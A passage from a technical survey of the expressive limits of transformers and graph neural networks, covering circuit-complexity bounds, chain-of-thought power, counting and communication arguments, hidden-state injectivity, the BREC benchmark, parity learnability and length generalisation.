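*TC0 wires*, an entry in a list of open problems, recorded the question of whether TC0 and NC1 differ as open on 10 August 2026. The known lower bounds are close in form to what a proof that they differ would need. A threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c about 2.41, to compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd). At depth 5, this is n^1.012. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every c above 1 at all large enough depths, would separate the two classes. A bound for parity can't separate them, because parity is in TC0.

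One obstacle is that TC0 contains functions that cryptographers believe to be indistinguishable from random ones. If they are right, a proof that TC0 circuits cannot compute some function cannot rely on an easily testable property that most functions have and TC0 functions lack, because testing for that property would distinguish these functions from random ones. Progress on small cases is still far from a separation. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the lower bound for depth 2 to about n^2.5 gates, but for a function in a class much larger than NC1.

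AI systems have recently produced results on several related questions. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that some problems require trying nearly every possible answer. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof shows that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of a matrix. An OpenAI preprint from the same month contains the first lower bound for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than the input, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer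 science problem*. The bound is n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a, for checking whether a list contains a duplicate.

None of these results resolves whether TC0 equals NC1. The announcement about the exponential time hypothesis is still relevant to how far the permutation limit can be trusted. Hundreds of studies rely on that hypothesis, and the permutation limit likewise relies on an unproved assumption, that TC0 and NC1 differ. The containment of transformers in TC0 is a theorem that requires no such assumption.

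### Intermediate steps

The main reply to these limits is that a language model can write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. For the cups, it can write down the current arrangement after each rearrangement. Each step then depends only on the previous arrangement and the next rearrangement in the list, so a fixed table with 120 × 120 entries covers every case. A list of n rearrangements takes n steps, and the number of layers stays the same.

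The same idea lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's description, each token the transformer writes records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the head was in the same place, and reads what the machine wrote there. For instance, if the head has moved right, right and left, the sum is 1, and the transformer looks for the most recent earlier step at cell 1.

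The first part uses attention to count. Attention returns the sum of the moves divided by the number of steps t, so the same cell gives different numbers at different times. The transformer can also compute 1/t. Rescaling the two numbers together to a fixed length removes their common factor of 1/t, so the same cell always gives the same vector.

How much this adds depends on the number of steps. The table gives the results for an input of length n:

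| Intermediate steps | Attention | Precision | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | Soft | Fixed | Only languages in AC0 |
| About log n | Soft | Logarithmic | Only languages in TC0 |
| About n | Average hard | Logarithmic | Everything decidable in linear time, nothing beyond quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Average hard | Logarithmic | Exactly what is decidable in polynomial time |
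| Unbounded | Soft | Logarithmic | Everything a Turing machine can recognise |

With about n chain-of-thought steps, a transformer can solve the permutation task whether or not TC0 equals NC1. With polynomially many steps, bounded depth no longer rules out any problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. No one has proved that this class of problems is larger than TC0, but for decoders of limited width, communication bounds prove that chains of thought help without assuming that it is.

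Intermediate steps can take a transformer beyond the TC0 bound only if the model writes enough of them. A logarithmic number is too few, and a model that answers immediately also stays within the bound. Even with many steps, a single pass through the layers produces each token, so each step must itself be a problem in TC0. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that a trained model will write the correct intermediate results.

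Transformers with chains of polynomial length still cannot solve problems that require more than polynomial time. Finding a group of 300 mutual friends in a large social network, when the group size is part of the input, is such a problem if and only if P does not equal NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

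Low precision can also cancel the benefit of generating extra tokens. The fixed-precision encoder–decoder transformers that Ahvonen and colleagues study can generate any number of tokens before accepting, but they can still count each symbol only up to some bound. After enough steps, the earlier tokens provide no new information and the latest token alone determines the next one, so a transformer that never stops eventually repeats a cycle in which no token occurs twice.

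## Limits from counting states, bits and parameters

By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more inputs than possible vectors, some inputs must share a vector. Limits derived this way require no formal logic and little knowledge of the architecture, but they usually don't identify which inputs a network confuses.

### More strings than vectors

A vector of d numbers with b bits each has at most 2^(db) values. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the vector that the last layer produces at the last position. Suppose this vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits in total, and the vocabulary has 131,072 (2^17) tokens. There are 2^(17 · 3,856) = 2^65,552 strings of 3,856 tokens but at most 2^65,536 vectors, so at least two of these strings must have the same final vector and therefore the same next-token probabilities. The argument fails for strings of 3,855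 tokens, because there are only 2^65,535 of them.

This is true of every setting of the weights, but different settings may merge different pairs of strings. The argument therefore shows that no single network separates all the strings. It does not show that there is a pair that no network in the class can separate, as there is for GNNs with the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs.

Two strings with the same final vector get the same probabilities for the next token. This is an error only if the correct next tokens differ, and a yes-or-no answer needs just one of the vector's 65,536 bits. A transformer also keeps vectors for all earlier positions in every layer. When the model processes another token, attention can read those vectors, so the model may still continue the two strings differently.

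If two strings lead a recurrent network with a fixed-size state to the same state, the network treats them identically whatever follows. Once strings are long enough, some of them must share a state, so the network cannot repeat every string back. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, point out that linear attention is also recurrent. It replaces the exponential of the score with a product φ(Q xᵢ) · φ(K xⱼ), so a head can keep running sums instead of all earlier vectors. For a head of dimension d, the sums take up d² + d numbers. With d = 128 and 16 bits per number, that is 264,192 bits, so at least two strings of 15,541 tokens leave such a head in the same state. Adding heads and layers only increases the length at which this must happen.

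*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) tested how much of a vector's capacity a trained language model can use. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted one or more extra input vectors until the model reproduced a given text from them. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers could in theory hold about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector. The best result from a single vector, across several models, was 1,568 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which adds tokens one at a time until exact reproduction fails, found that the model decoding the vector limits how much fits. In both papers an optimiser chose the vector, so the results do not show how much a transformer itself writes into its last position.

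### Why different prompts can have different vectors and still merge

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely get different final vectors, but their injectivity theorem assumes exact arithmetic. If the final vector consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, as in the example above, the theorem's conclusion is false for any context of 3,856 tokens or more.

The proof requires the network to separate two prompts. If they differ in length or in their last token, the network can do this using only the last token and its position. Otherwise, one head can attend almost entirely to an earlier position where they differ.

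Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts sampled from Wikipedia, web text and code, which gives about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two final-layer vectors was 0.62, and the threshold for a collision was 10⁻⁶. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each by every token in the vocabulary. None of the resulting 343 billion pairs per model collided either.

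Such tests cannot rule out collisions among all strings. If final vectors were spread at random over 2^65,536 values, the chance of a collision in five billion (about 2³²) pairs would be about 2^(−65,504). We would therefore expect to see none, even though the pigeonhole principle guarantees collisions among longer strings.

The vectors carry enough information to recover ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm starts at the first position and tries tokens until one produces the observed vector, then moves to the next position. For GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens, in 28 seconds on average. Both this algorithm and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of GPT-2, use the vectors at every position of one layer. The pigeonhole bound above does not apply to that larger set of vectors, which grows with the prompt.

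Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They compared a string with the same string plus one more copy of its last token. If the influence of position encodings fades to zero with distance, the final vectors of the two strings become arbitrarily close as the string grows, an effect they call representational collapse.

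This happens because attention computes an average. A head that attends equally to all positions and averages the digits returns 299/300 for a 0 followed by 299 ones, and 300/301 for a 0 followed by 300 ones. These averages differ by about 0.000011. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so both averages round to 255/256.

The two results are compatible. Nikolaou and colleagues fix a maximum prompt length, which makes the set of prompts finite, so the smallest distance between their vectors can be positive. That distance can still shrink towards zero as the maximum grows, as 1/n does. Barbero and colleagues let the length grow, and rounding merges the vectors once their distance falls below the spacing of the available numbers. The tests also used different strings. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled prompts from Wikipedia and a code collection,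 and two such prompts differ almost everywhere. Barbero and colleagues chose pairs that differ by a single repeated token.

Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B how many ones a string contained, and compared its final vectors for strings of ones that differed in length by one. The difference between the vectors was close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits were random. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

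They also asked Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024, for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in 0. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. This is weaker evidence of a hard limit, because a hint to check carefully improved the answers considerably. The model could evidently still detect the 0 at lengths where it had answered wrongly.

The theorem's assumption about position encodings also means that it does not automatically cover models with rotary encodings. In these models, the score for a fixed pair of vectors Q xᵢ and K xⱼ is a sum of cosine waves in the distance between the positions, which keeps oscillating instead of fading to zero.

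Later work has measured how rounding affects the distances. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights changes the network, but the new network can still compute its vectors in a finer format. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), von Strauss instead rounded the vectors inside Llama-3 and Qwen models. The sampled prompts produced no collisions at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

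For the hardest pairs, the distance between vectors relative to the number of differing tokens also shrank as prompts got longer, which agrees with Barbero and colleagues. Von Strauss extends the injectivity theorem to each layer separately, but notes that the guarantee may fail if training clips weights or uses low-precision updates.

### How many bits attention can pass

The pigeonhole principle gives stronger results when a specific part of the input has to pass through a narrow channel. Communication complexity is the study of this situation. An input is divided between parties with unlimited computing power, and the goal is to determine how many bits they must exchange to find the answer.

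*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applied this to function composition. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n possible mothers, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. If g gives the mother and f the profession, the answer is f(g(John)).

Imagine that Faye holds the sentences about professions, Grace those about mothers, and Xavier the question. Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier but not to each other. Together they can compute the output of an attention head at the word "John", because it is a quotient of two sums over positions:

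y = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′).

Here F and F′ are the parts of the two sums that come from Faye's tokens, and the other letters work in the same way. F is a vector of d numbers and F′ is a single number. With H heads and b bits per number, Faye therefore sends only H(d + 1)b bits, however long the list of professions is. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so it takes n log₂ n bits to identify one.
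2. If Faye sends fewer bits, two different functions f and f′ lead to the same message.
3. These functions give different professions for at least one woman z.
4. If John's mother is z, Xavier receives the same messages in both cases and gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

A single attention layer can therefore solve the task only if H(d + 1)b is at least n log₂ n. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, H(d + 1)b is 66,048, so the layer cannot solve the task once n exceeds about 5,300. Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often the layer fails. For n = 10,000 and randomly chosen functions, a layer of this size gives the wrong answer at least 16% of the time, whatever its weights.

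The layer must gather information about professions before it has the mother's name. A second layer solves this, because the first can bring the mother's name to the position of the question and the second can use it to look up her profession. Writing down the mother's name as an intermediate step also works. But Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer may need on the order of √(n/(Hdb)) intermediate steps for longer chains of functions.

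Similar arguments apply to other tasks and architectures. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a version of the composition bound for a single layer of a state space model. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies the task of choosing the next node in a depth-first search. A single attention layer must bring on the order of N² bits to the output position, but about N log N bits per layer are enough with two layers. The paper does not claim a corresponding gap in parameter count or running time.

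*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies idealised transformers that can handle inputs of any length. Suppose one party holds the first half of an input of 2N symbols and another holds the second half. The second party can compute every vector in its own half after receiving about log N bits from the first. Checking whether the halves are identical requires about N bits, so these transformers cannot do it on long inputs.

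In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) construct, for every b, a version of the task of comparing two strings that some one-layer transformer can solve with b bits per number but none can solve with b − 1. This result is for fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. For floating-point numbers and soft attention, the gap between the precision shown to be enough and the precision shown to be too little is only slightly wider. Chakrabarti and colleagues also report that Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) found bounds that do not depend on precision. Instead of counting bits, these bounds use a measure of how many different patterns of answers a function can produce.

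### Several layers

With more layers, the division between Faye, Grace and Xavier no longer works, because after the first layer a party's vectors may contain information from the others. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, solved this problem for decoders, in which no position attends to later ones. The vectors for text early in the prompt therefore contain no information about later text, in any layer.

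Their task exploits this restriction by listing the functions in the wrong order. The prompt gives tables for the functions z_L, …, z₁, followed by a starting value z₀ and a query w = (w₁, …, w_(L−1)). The answer is i_L, where

i₁ = z₁(z₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1)).

The function used last comes first in the input, so the positions that hold its table have no information about which entry will be needed. Its table is also far larger than the later ones, so the positions after it cannot store all of it.

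Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with L layers cannot solve this task for prompts of n tokens if

Hdb ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

The proof treats each function as belonging to a separate player and each layer as a round of messages. It maintains a large set of possible tables for the early functions, all of which have led to identical messages so far. In each round it fixes a message shared by the most tables, so the set stays large by the pigeonhole principle. It also ensures that many intermediate values remain possible. After L rounds, the player with the query cannot distinguish between many versions of z_L, and two of them give different answers for some input that can still occur.

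A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve the task with a size that grows only as a power of log n. A single-layer decoder can also solve it by writing L intermediate steps. This proves that such steps can help, without relying on any unproved assumption.

For two layers, the theorem applies only when Hdb ≤ n^(1/256). The example with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits has Hdb = 65,536 = 2¹⁶, so the theorem covers it only for prompts of at least 2^4,096 tokens. The theorem therefore shows a difference in growth rates but does not predict a failure at any length a computer could process.

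Encoders, which let every position read every other, are harder to analyse. For this task, an encoder needs only about log L layers. A comparable lower bound for encoders would imply a bound for threshold circuits much stronger than the known one of n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires at depth d. Chen and colleagues avoid that obstacle because their proof relies on information flowing only one way in a decoder. In February 2026, Chakrabarti and colleagues called Chen and colleagues' result the only unconditional lower bound for transformers with several layers.

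Ye and colleagues have since extended the method to models that add layers of linear attention, whose fixed-size state limits how much information they can pass on. For L = 2, one layer of full attention followed by 4,096 layers of linear attention fails on long enough prompts, while three layers of full attention succeed. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same communication model for a related task, the iterated index function.

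### Counting parameters

The previous arguments count the inputs a network must tell apart. Counting the possible networks shows a limit on the functions an architecture can compute. An architecture with p parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(pb) parameter settings. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions on n bits, because each of the 2ⁿ inputs can have either answer. If pb is less than 2ⁿ, the architecture cannot compute some of these functions.

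An architecture with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights. There are 2^(2⁴⁴) yes-or-no functions on 44 bits, and 2⁴⁴ is about 1.76 × 10¹³, so the possible settings of the weights can compute at most one in 2^(1.5 trillion) of these functions. Three tokens from the vocabulary of 131,072 hold 51 bits, so the limit already applies to inputs of three tokens.

The count does not identify any of these functions. A typical one has no description much shorter than a table of all 17.6 trillion answers, unlike the tasks people set for a network, which usually have short descriptions. Proving that a particular task is hard requires using its structure, as the communication arguments do for composition. The difficulty of doing this for general circuits is why it is still unknown whether TC0 equals NC1.

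The argument also needs a finite number of bits per weight. Real weights have infinitely many possible settings, so counting them gives no bound directly. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, recovered a finite bound for feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. He showed that when inputs have limited precision, fractions with a limited number of digits can replace the real weights without changing any of the network's yes-or-no answers.

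The proof turns the required answers into a system of linear inequalities for transformed weights. If such a system has integer coefficients of limited size and has a solution, it also has a solution in fractions with numerators and denominators of limited size. A network with p parameters, inputs of 0s and 1s, and units that each feed into only one other unit can compute at most 2^(O(p² log p)) functions. If the depth is fixed, copying units can ensure that each feeds into only one other, but this makes the network polynomially larger.

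Some restriction on the activation function is necessary. Maass cites Eduardo Sontag's construction of a smooth, steadily increasing activation function that lets a network of two units compute any yes-or-no function on any number of bits, if its weights can be large enough.

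## Whether trained networks follow the theorems

A limit theorem holds for every setting of the weights, so measurements can only show whether the inputs it concerns occur in practice. For an expressibility theorem, which proves that suitable weights exist, measurements can show whether training finds them.

### How many graphs colour refinement confuses

László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved in 1980 that colour refinement identifies almost all graphs. If we draw a graph on n nodes by tossing a fair coin for each possible edge, the probability that colour refinement separates it from every non-isomorphic graph tends to 1 as n grows.

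In almost all large graphs, two rounds are enough to give every node its own colour. After round 1, a node's colour records its number of neighbours, and in these graphs the nodes with the most neighbours (about n^0.15 of them) all have different numbers of neighbours. After round 2, every other node's colour records which of these special nodes it is joined to. Two given nodes agree on 3 log₂ n special nodes with probability of about 1/n³, and there are fewer than n²/2 pairs of nodes, so for large n it is very unlikely that any pair agrees. After one more round, the colours list all the edges.

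Molecules are not random graphs in this sense. A carbon atom has at most four neighbours, so many atoms start out alike. The theorem does not establish how often two real molecules share their colours, which has to be found by counting.

*1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) reports how many of the distinct graphs in each of eleven standard datasets colour refinement identifies. One round identified all of them in eight datasets and more than 94% in two others. In MUTAG, a set of 188 compounds, the share was 32% after one round, 93% after two and 96% after three, which left six of the 164 distinct molecules confused. Three rounds identified every distinct graph in the other ten datasets.

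A much larger count from November 2026 is consistent with this. In *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output*, Naik and Krishnan (2026) applied colour refinement to 232,191 molecules from the MOSES collection, and it separated all of the roughly 27 billion pairs. However, their selection of molecules favours this result. They study quantum circuits shaped like molecules, and their method rejects any molecule in which every atom has a symmetric counterpart, which excludes both decaprismane and dodecahedrane.

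Naik and Krishnan also searched all graphs with up to seven atoms and found six pairs of acceptable molecules that colour refinement cannot distinguish. One pair is 7-azabicyclo[2.2.1]heptane and dicyclopropylamine. In both, a nitrogen atom is bonded to two CH groups, each CH is bonded to two CH₂ groups, and each CH₂ is bonded to one CH and one other CH₂. Each linked pair of CH₂ groups bridges the two CH groups in the first molecule but forms a three-membered ring with a single CH in the second.

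*Message Detouring* (2024) reports that up to 12% of real-world graphs fail the original tests, a higher figure than Zopf's. Its rule is stricter, because a graph passes only if the test separates it from every graph with a different label. Two identical graphs with different labels would also fail, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Trained networks and the best possible fit

Zopf also computed the highest accuracy that any function of the colours could reach on each dataset, then trained networks to fit the same data. The table gives percentages for one round of refinement and one layer of message passing. The third column gives results for a feedforward network whose input is the number of nodes of each colour. GCN, or graph convolutional network, is an older design that takes a weighted average over neighbours.

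| Dataset | Best possible | Network on colour counts | GIN | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 90.7 |
| PROTEINS | 99.7 | 99.7 | 92.6 | 76.6 |
| COLLAB | 98.0 | 97.9 | 76.2 | 71.7 |
| IMDB-M | 63.3 | 63.2 | 59.5 | 37.9 |
| REDDIT-M-5K | 100 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 50.6 |

The ceiling for IMDB-M is low because only 19% of its graphs have no identical copy, and many copies carry different labels. Even a perfect isomorphism test could not do better than 63.3%. Colour refinement does not lower this ceiling, since it identifies every distinct graph in the dataset. On REDDIT-M-5K, a perfect fit is expressible, but training fell far short of it. Zopf suggests that a better training procedure might improve the results.

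Zopf concludes that limited expressiveness does not hurt the performance of message-passing networks in practice. The data support this for fitting standard datasets, but they are weaker evidence about performance on new graphs, since a network can fit any dataset perfectly if it gives every graph its own vector and memorises the labels.

### BREC, a benchmark of hard pairs

The BREC benchmark contains only pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart. Wang and Zhang (2023) assembled its 400 pairs in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, with 10 to 198 nodes per graph. They include 140 pairs of regular graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours, and 100 pairs built by the Cai-Fürer-Immerman (CFI) method.

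Wang and Zhang train a new network for each pair of graphs, which the definition of separating power allows, with a loss that pushes the two output vectors apart. To rule out rounding errors, they renumber the nodes of both graphs many times and apply a statistical test. A pair counts as separated only if the test finds a consistent difference between the two graphs and no such difference between renumbered copies of the same graph.

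The table shows how many pairs several methods separate. What BREC's authors call 3-WL is 2-WL in the convention used here.

| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-WL algorithm | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 (67.5%) |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 (58.2%) |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 (70.2%) |
| DropGNN | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 (44.2%) |
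| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 (19.8%) |

PPGN, Maron and colleagues' network on pairs of nodes, has the same separating power as 2-WL. It matched 2-WL on every type of graph except the CFI pairs, where it separated 23 and 2-WL separated 60. The CFI graphs are large and sparse, so refinement takes many rounds, and the network needs a layer for each round. Wang and Zhang found that adding layers helps only up to a point, and they suspect that the vectors of different nodes become too similar in deeper networks.

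I²-GNN, which runs message passing on subgraphs around each node, beat 2-WL on regular graphs because it can count longer cycles. DropGNN deletes random nodes, and the resulting noise makes small differences hard to detect. Graphormer, a transformer that uses the distances between nodes, separated 79 pairs, close to the 83 that the corresponding refinement algorithm separates.

Newer networks have reached the theoretical limit that PPGN fell short of. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, keep a vector for every pair of nodes (i, k) and update it by attention over all intermediate nodes j, combining the vectors of (i, j) and (j, k). They prove that this network separates no more than 2-WL, and on BREC it separated the same 270 pairs as 2-WL. Versions that use triples and quadruples separated 95.0% and 99.8% of the pairs, matching 3-WL and 4-WL pair by pair. PPGN's shortfall on the CFI graphs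 therefore came from its training and design, since another network with the same limit reached it. The larger versions need a lot of computation. On a graph with 198 nodes, a layer that works on quadruples combines about 3 × 10¹¹ sets of vectors.

High scores do not require a neural network. In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) separated 292 pairs (73%) with four numbers computed directly from each graph, including its radius. Only 12 of these were CFI pairs. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) similarly found that networks given a single measure of distance between nodes separated every basic, regular and extension pair that 2-WL can separate, but fewer CFI pairs than 2-WL.

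### The dispute over separating power

Critics doubt that such scores matter for real tasks. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023) surveyed 18 practitioners for *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* and found that the practitioners' ideas of expressive power did not match the k-WL tests. The researchers recommend defining expressive power through benchmarks instead. Von Moos and colleagues found that simple models were often competitive with message-passing networks and transformers on 26 datasets, and sometimes better.

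Even when a more expressive network performs better, its ability to distinguish more graphs may not be the reason. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) cites cases where such networks did better without distinguishing any more of the benchmark's graphs than less expressive networks did. It also cites models that ignore edges entirely and still outperform sophisticated GNNs on some tasks.

Defenders reply that confused pairs do occur. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) collects several pairs of molecules that colour refinement cannot separate, including the two hydrocarbons discussed earlier. Electronic circuits provide an example with larger consequences. An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Three inverters in a ring oscillate, while six in a ring have two stable states and work as a memory cell. Colour refinement cannot separate two rings of three from one ring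 of six, which is the standard example of a confused pair, and this remains true with the directed edges of a circuit. A message-passing network given only the components and wires must therefore make the same prediction for both. This shows that the limit can matter for circuits, but not how often it does.

The defenders' stronger argument concerns molecular properties that depend on counting rings. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) holds that expressiveness is the bottleneck for these properties, though it grants that data is the bottleneck for many node-labelling tasks. Zopf's counts do not refute the claim about rings. If all molecules in a dataset have different colours, some function of the colours gives the number of rings in each, but that function may be little more than a lookup table, which is useless for a new molecule.

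Experiments by Yu and colleagues support the point on artificial data. In six tasks that required counting different kinds of cycles in a whole graph, an ordinary message-passing network had a mean absolute error between 0.146 and 0.358, while FloydNet's was at most 0.001. A network's accuracy in counting a given pattern is a finer measure than the number of pairs it separates, and can be matched to the task. *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (2024) lists several measures of this kind and argues that the theory must also cover training and generalisation.

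In any model, two inputs can count as separated even though their outputs differ by too little to be useful. Naik and Krishnan's simplest quantum circuits, which are not GNNs, give identical outputs for 1,997 pairs of MOSES molecules. Small changes to the design separate 1,988 of these pairs exactly, but the typical distance between their output states is then only about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, compared with about 0.04 for other pairs of molecules with the same formula. In a smaller test on another dataset, training pushed ordinary pairs further apart but left the formerly identical pairs as close as before.

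On present evidence, the critics are right about the standard datasets, where colour refinement distinguishes almost all the graphs, so the differences in accuracy must have other causes. Separating power still determines whether a network can do a task at all, which matters most when the answer depends on cycles.

### Parity is expressible but hard to learn

Parity, or whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, is the best-known function that transformers can express but rarely learn. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer for it in 2022. In a simplified version that shows the difficulty, a start marker occupies position 0, and n bits follow, k of which are ones. Attention is unmasked, and the encoding of position i supplies i/(n + 1) and whether i is even.

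1. A head that attends equally to all positions gives each of them k/(n + 1). Another gives them 1/(n + 1), the share of the marker.
2. At even positions, the feedforward network computes ( ReLU(k − i + 1) − 2 · ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i − 1) ) / (n + 1). This is 1/(n + 1) at i = k and 0 elsewhere. At odd positions it outputs 0.
3. A second layer averages these values. The result is 1/(n + 1)² if k is even and 0 if k is odd.

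For five bits, the two results are 1/36 and 0. For a thousand bits, they differ by about one millionth, and the rest of the network must turn that difference into a clear yes or no.

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that this extends beyond a single construction. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. Parity of n bits has sensitivity n at every input, because every flip changes the answer. The majority function on 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a flip can change the answer only when the vote is 51 to 50. The function "starts with 1" has sensitivity 1.

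Flipping one bit changes an average over n positions by only about 1/n. To respond to every flip, a transformer must magnify tiny differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own spread. This also magnifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long inputs, weights that compute a highly sensitive function are isolated, meaning that small random changes to them cause a substantial loss. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such weights and tends to settle on less sensitive functions that also fit the training data.

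Consistent with the theory, the loss around trained solutions for parity became steeper in experiments as inputs got longer. Intermediate steps remove the difficulty. If the transformer outputs the parity of the bits read so far, each new value depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so its sensitivity is 2 at any length.

### Generalising to longer strings

A transformer may also fit all its training strings and then fail on longer ones. In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task at every length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* made this conjecture precise using C-RASP, a language whose programs compare counts. It proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve,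 and its predictions of success and failure largely held in experiments on a range of tasks.

No C-RASP program computes parity. On a string of n ones, each comparison of counts stays true or stays false once n is large enough. Any further count then grows at a constant rate, so comparisons that use it also settle. The program's final answer therefore stops changing, but the correct answer alternates with each added one. C-RASP thus predicts this failure, which the TC0 bound does not, because TC0 includes parity.

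*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) reports that this theory has been highly predictive but does not specify how long training strings must be. For transformers as powerful as C-RASP, except shallow ones, no general formula can give this length, because it grows faster with model size than any computable function. In October 2026, Henry and colleagues therefore derived bounds for the weaker fixed-precision transformers that match LTL[P].

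Their starting point is that two such transformers that agree on all strings up to some length C agree on all strings. Imagine an automaton that reads a string and enters a special state as soon as the two outputs differ. Because both transformers correspond to LTL[P], this automaton never returns to a state it has left. If some string leads to a disagreement, we can delete every symbol that doesn't change the state, and the shortened string is no longer than the longest chain of states. C is an upper bound on that chain. One of the two bounds in the paper is the binomial coefficient

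C = ( rL + s choose s ),

where L is the number of layers in the trained network, s the number of symbols in the alphabet and r a constant that depends on the number format.

A real training set is only a sample of strings. Suppose these are strings of random symbols with length up to K. Each symbol moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/s, until the automaton reaches a state it cannot leave. A string that moves it forward C times is sure to be informative, and the number of strings needed is inversely proportional to the probability that a string does so.

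With an alphabet of two symbols and C = 20, a string of length K = 20 works only if all twenty symbols move the automaton forward, which has a probability of about one in a million. With K = 40, at least twenty of the forty symbols must do so, which has a probability of 56%. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 590,000. Increasing the length further adds little, and additional strings help more.

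Henry and colleagues tested these predictions with ordinary training in 32-bit arithmetic, using ten random seeds and three families of tasks:

- detecting whether a string has had at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, for k from 4 to 7;
- detecting whether all k letters of an alphabet have occurred, for k from 10 to 20;
- listing which symbols have already followed the current symbol somewhere in the string, with 5 to 8 symbols.

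In the comparisons of string length with sample size, the test strings were five times as long as the training strings. Larger k required longer strings and more of them, as predicted. For the same total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings often gave much higher accuracy. The size of the trained network had little effect, although the bounds grow with network size.

These results confirm the shape of the bounds but not their values. Henry and colleagues show that any bound on the chain must grow at least linearly with the number of values in the number format, and a 32-bit format has about four billion values. The trained networks generalised from strings far too short for such a bound to guarantee generalisation. The researchers kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the experiment does not measure how often training achieves a perfect fit.

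### Which predictions held

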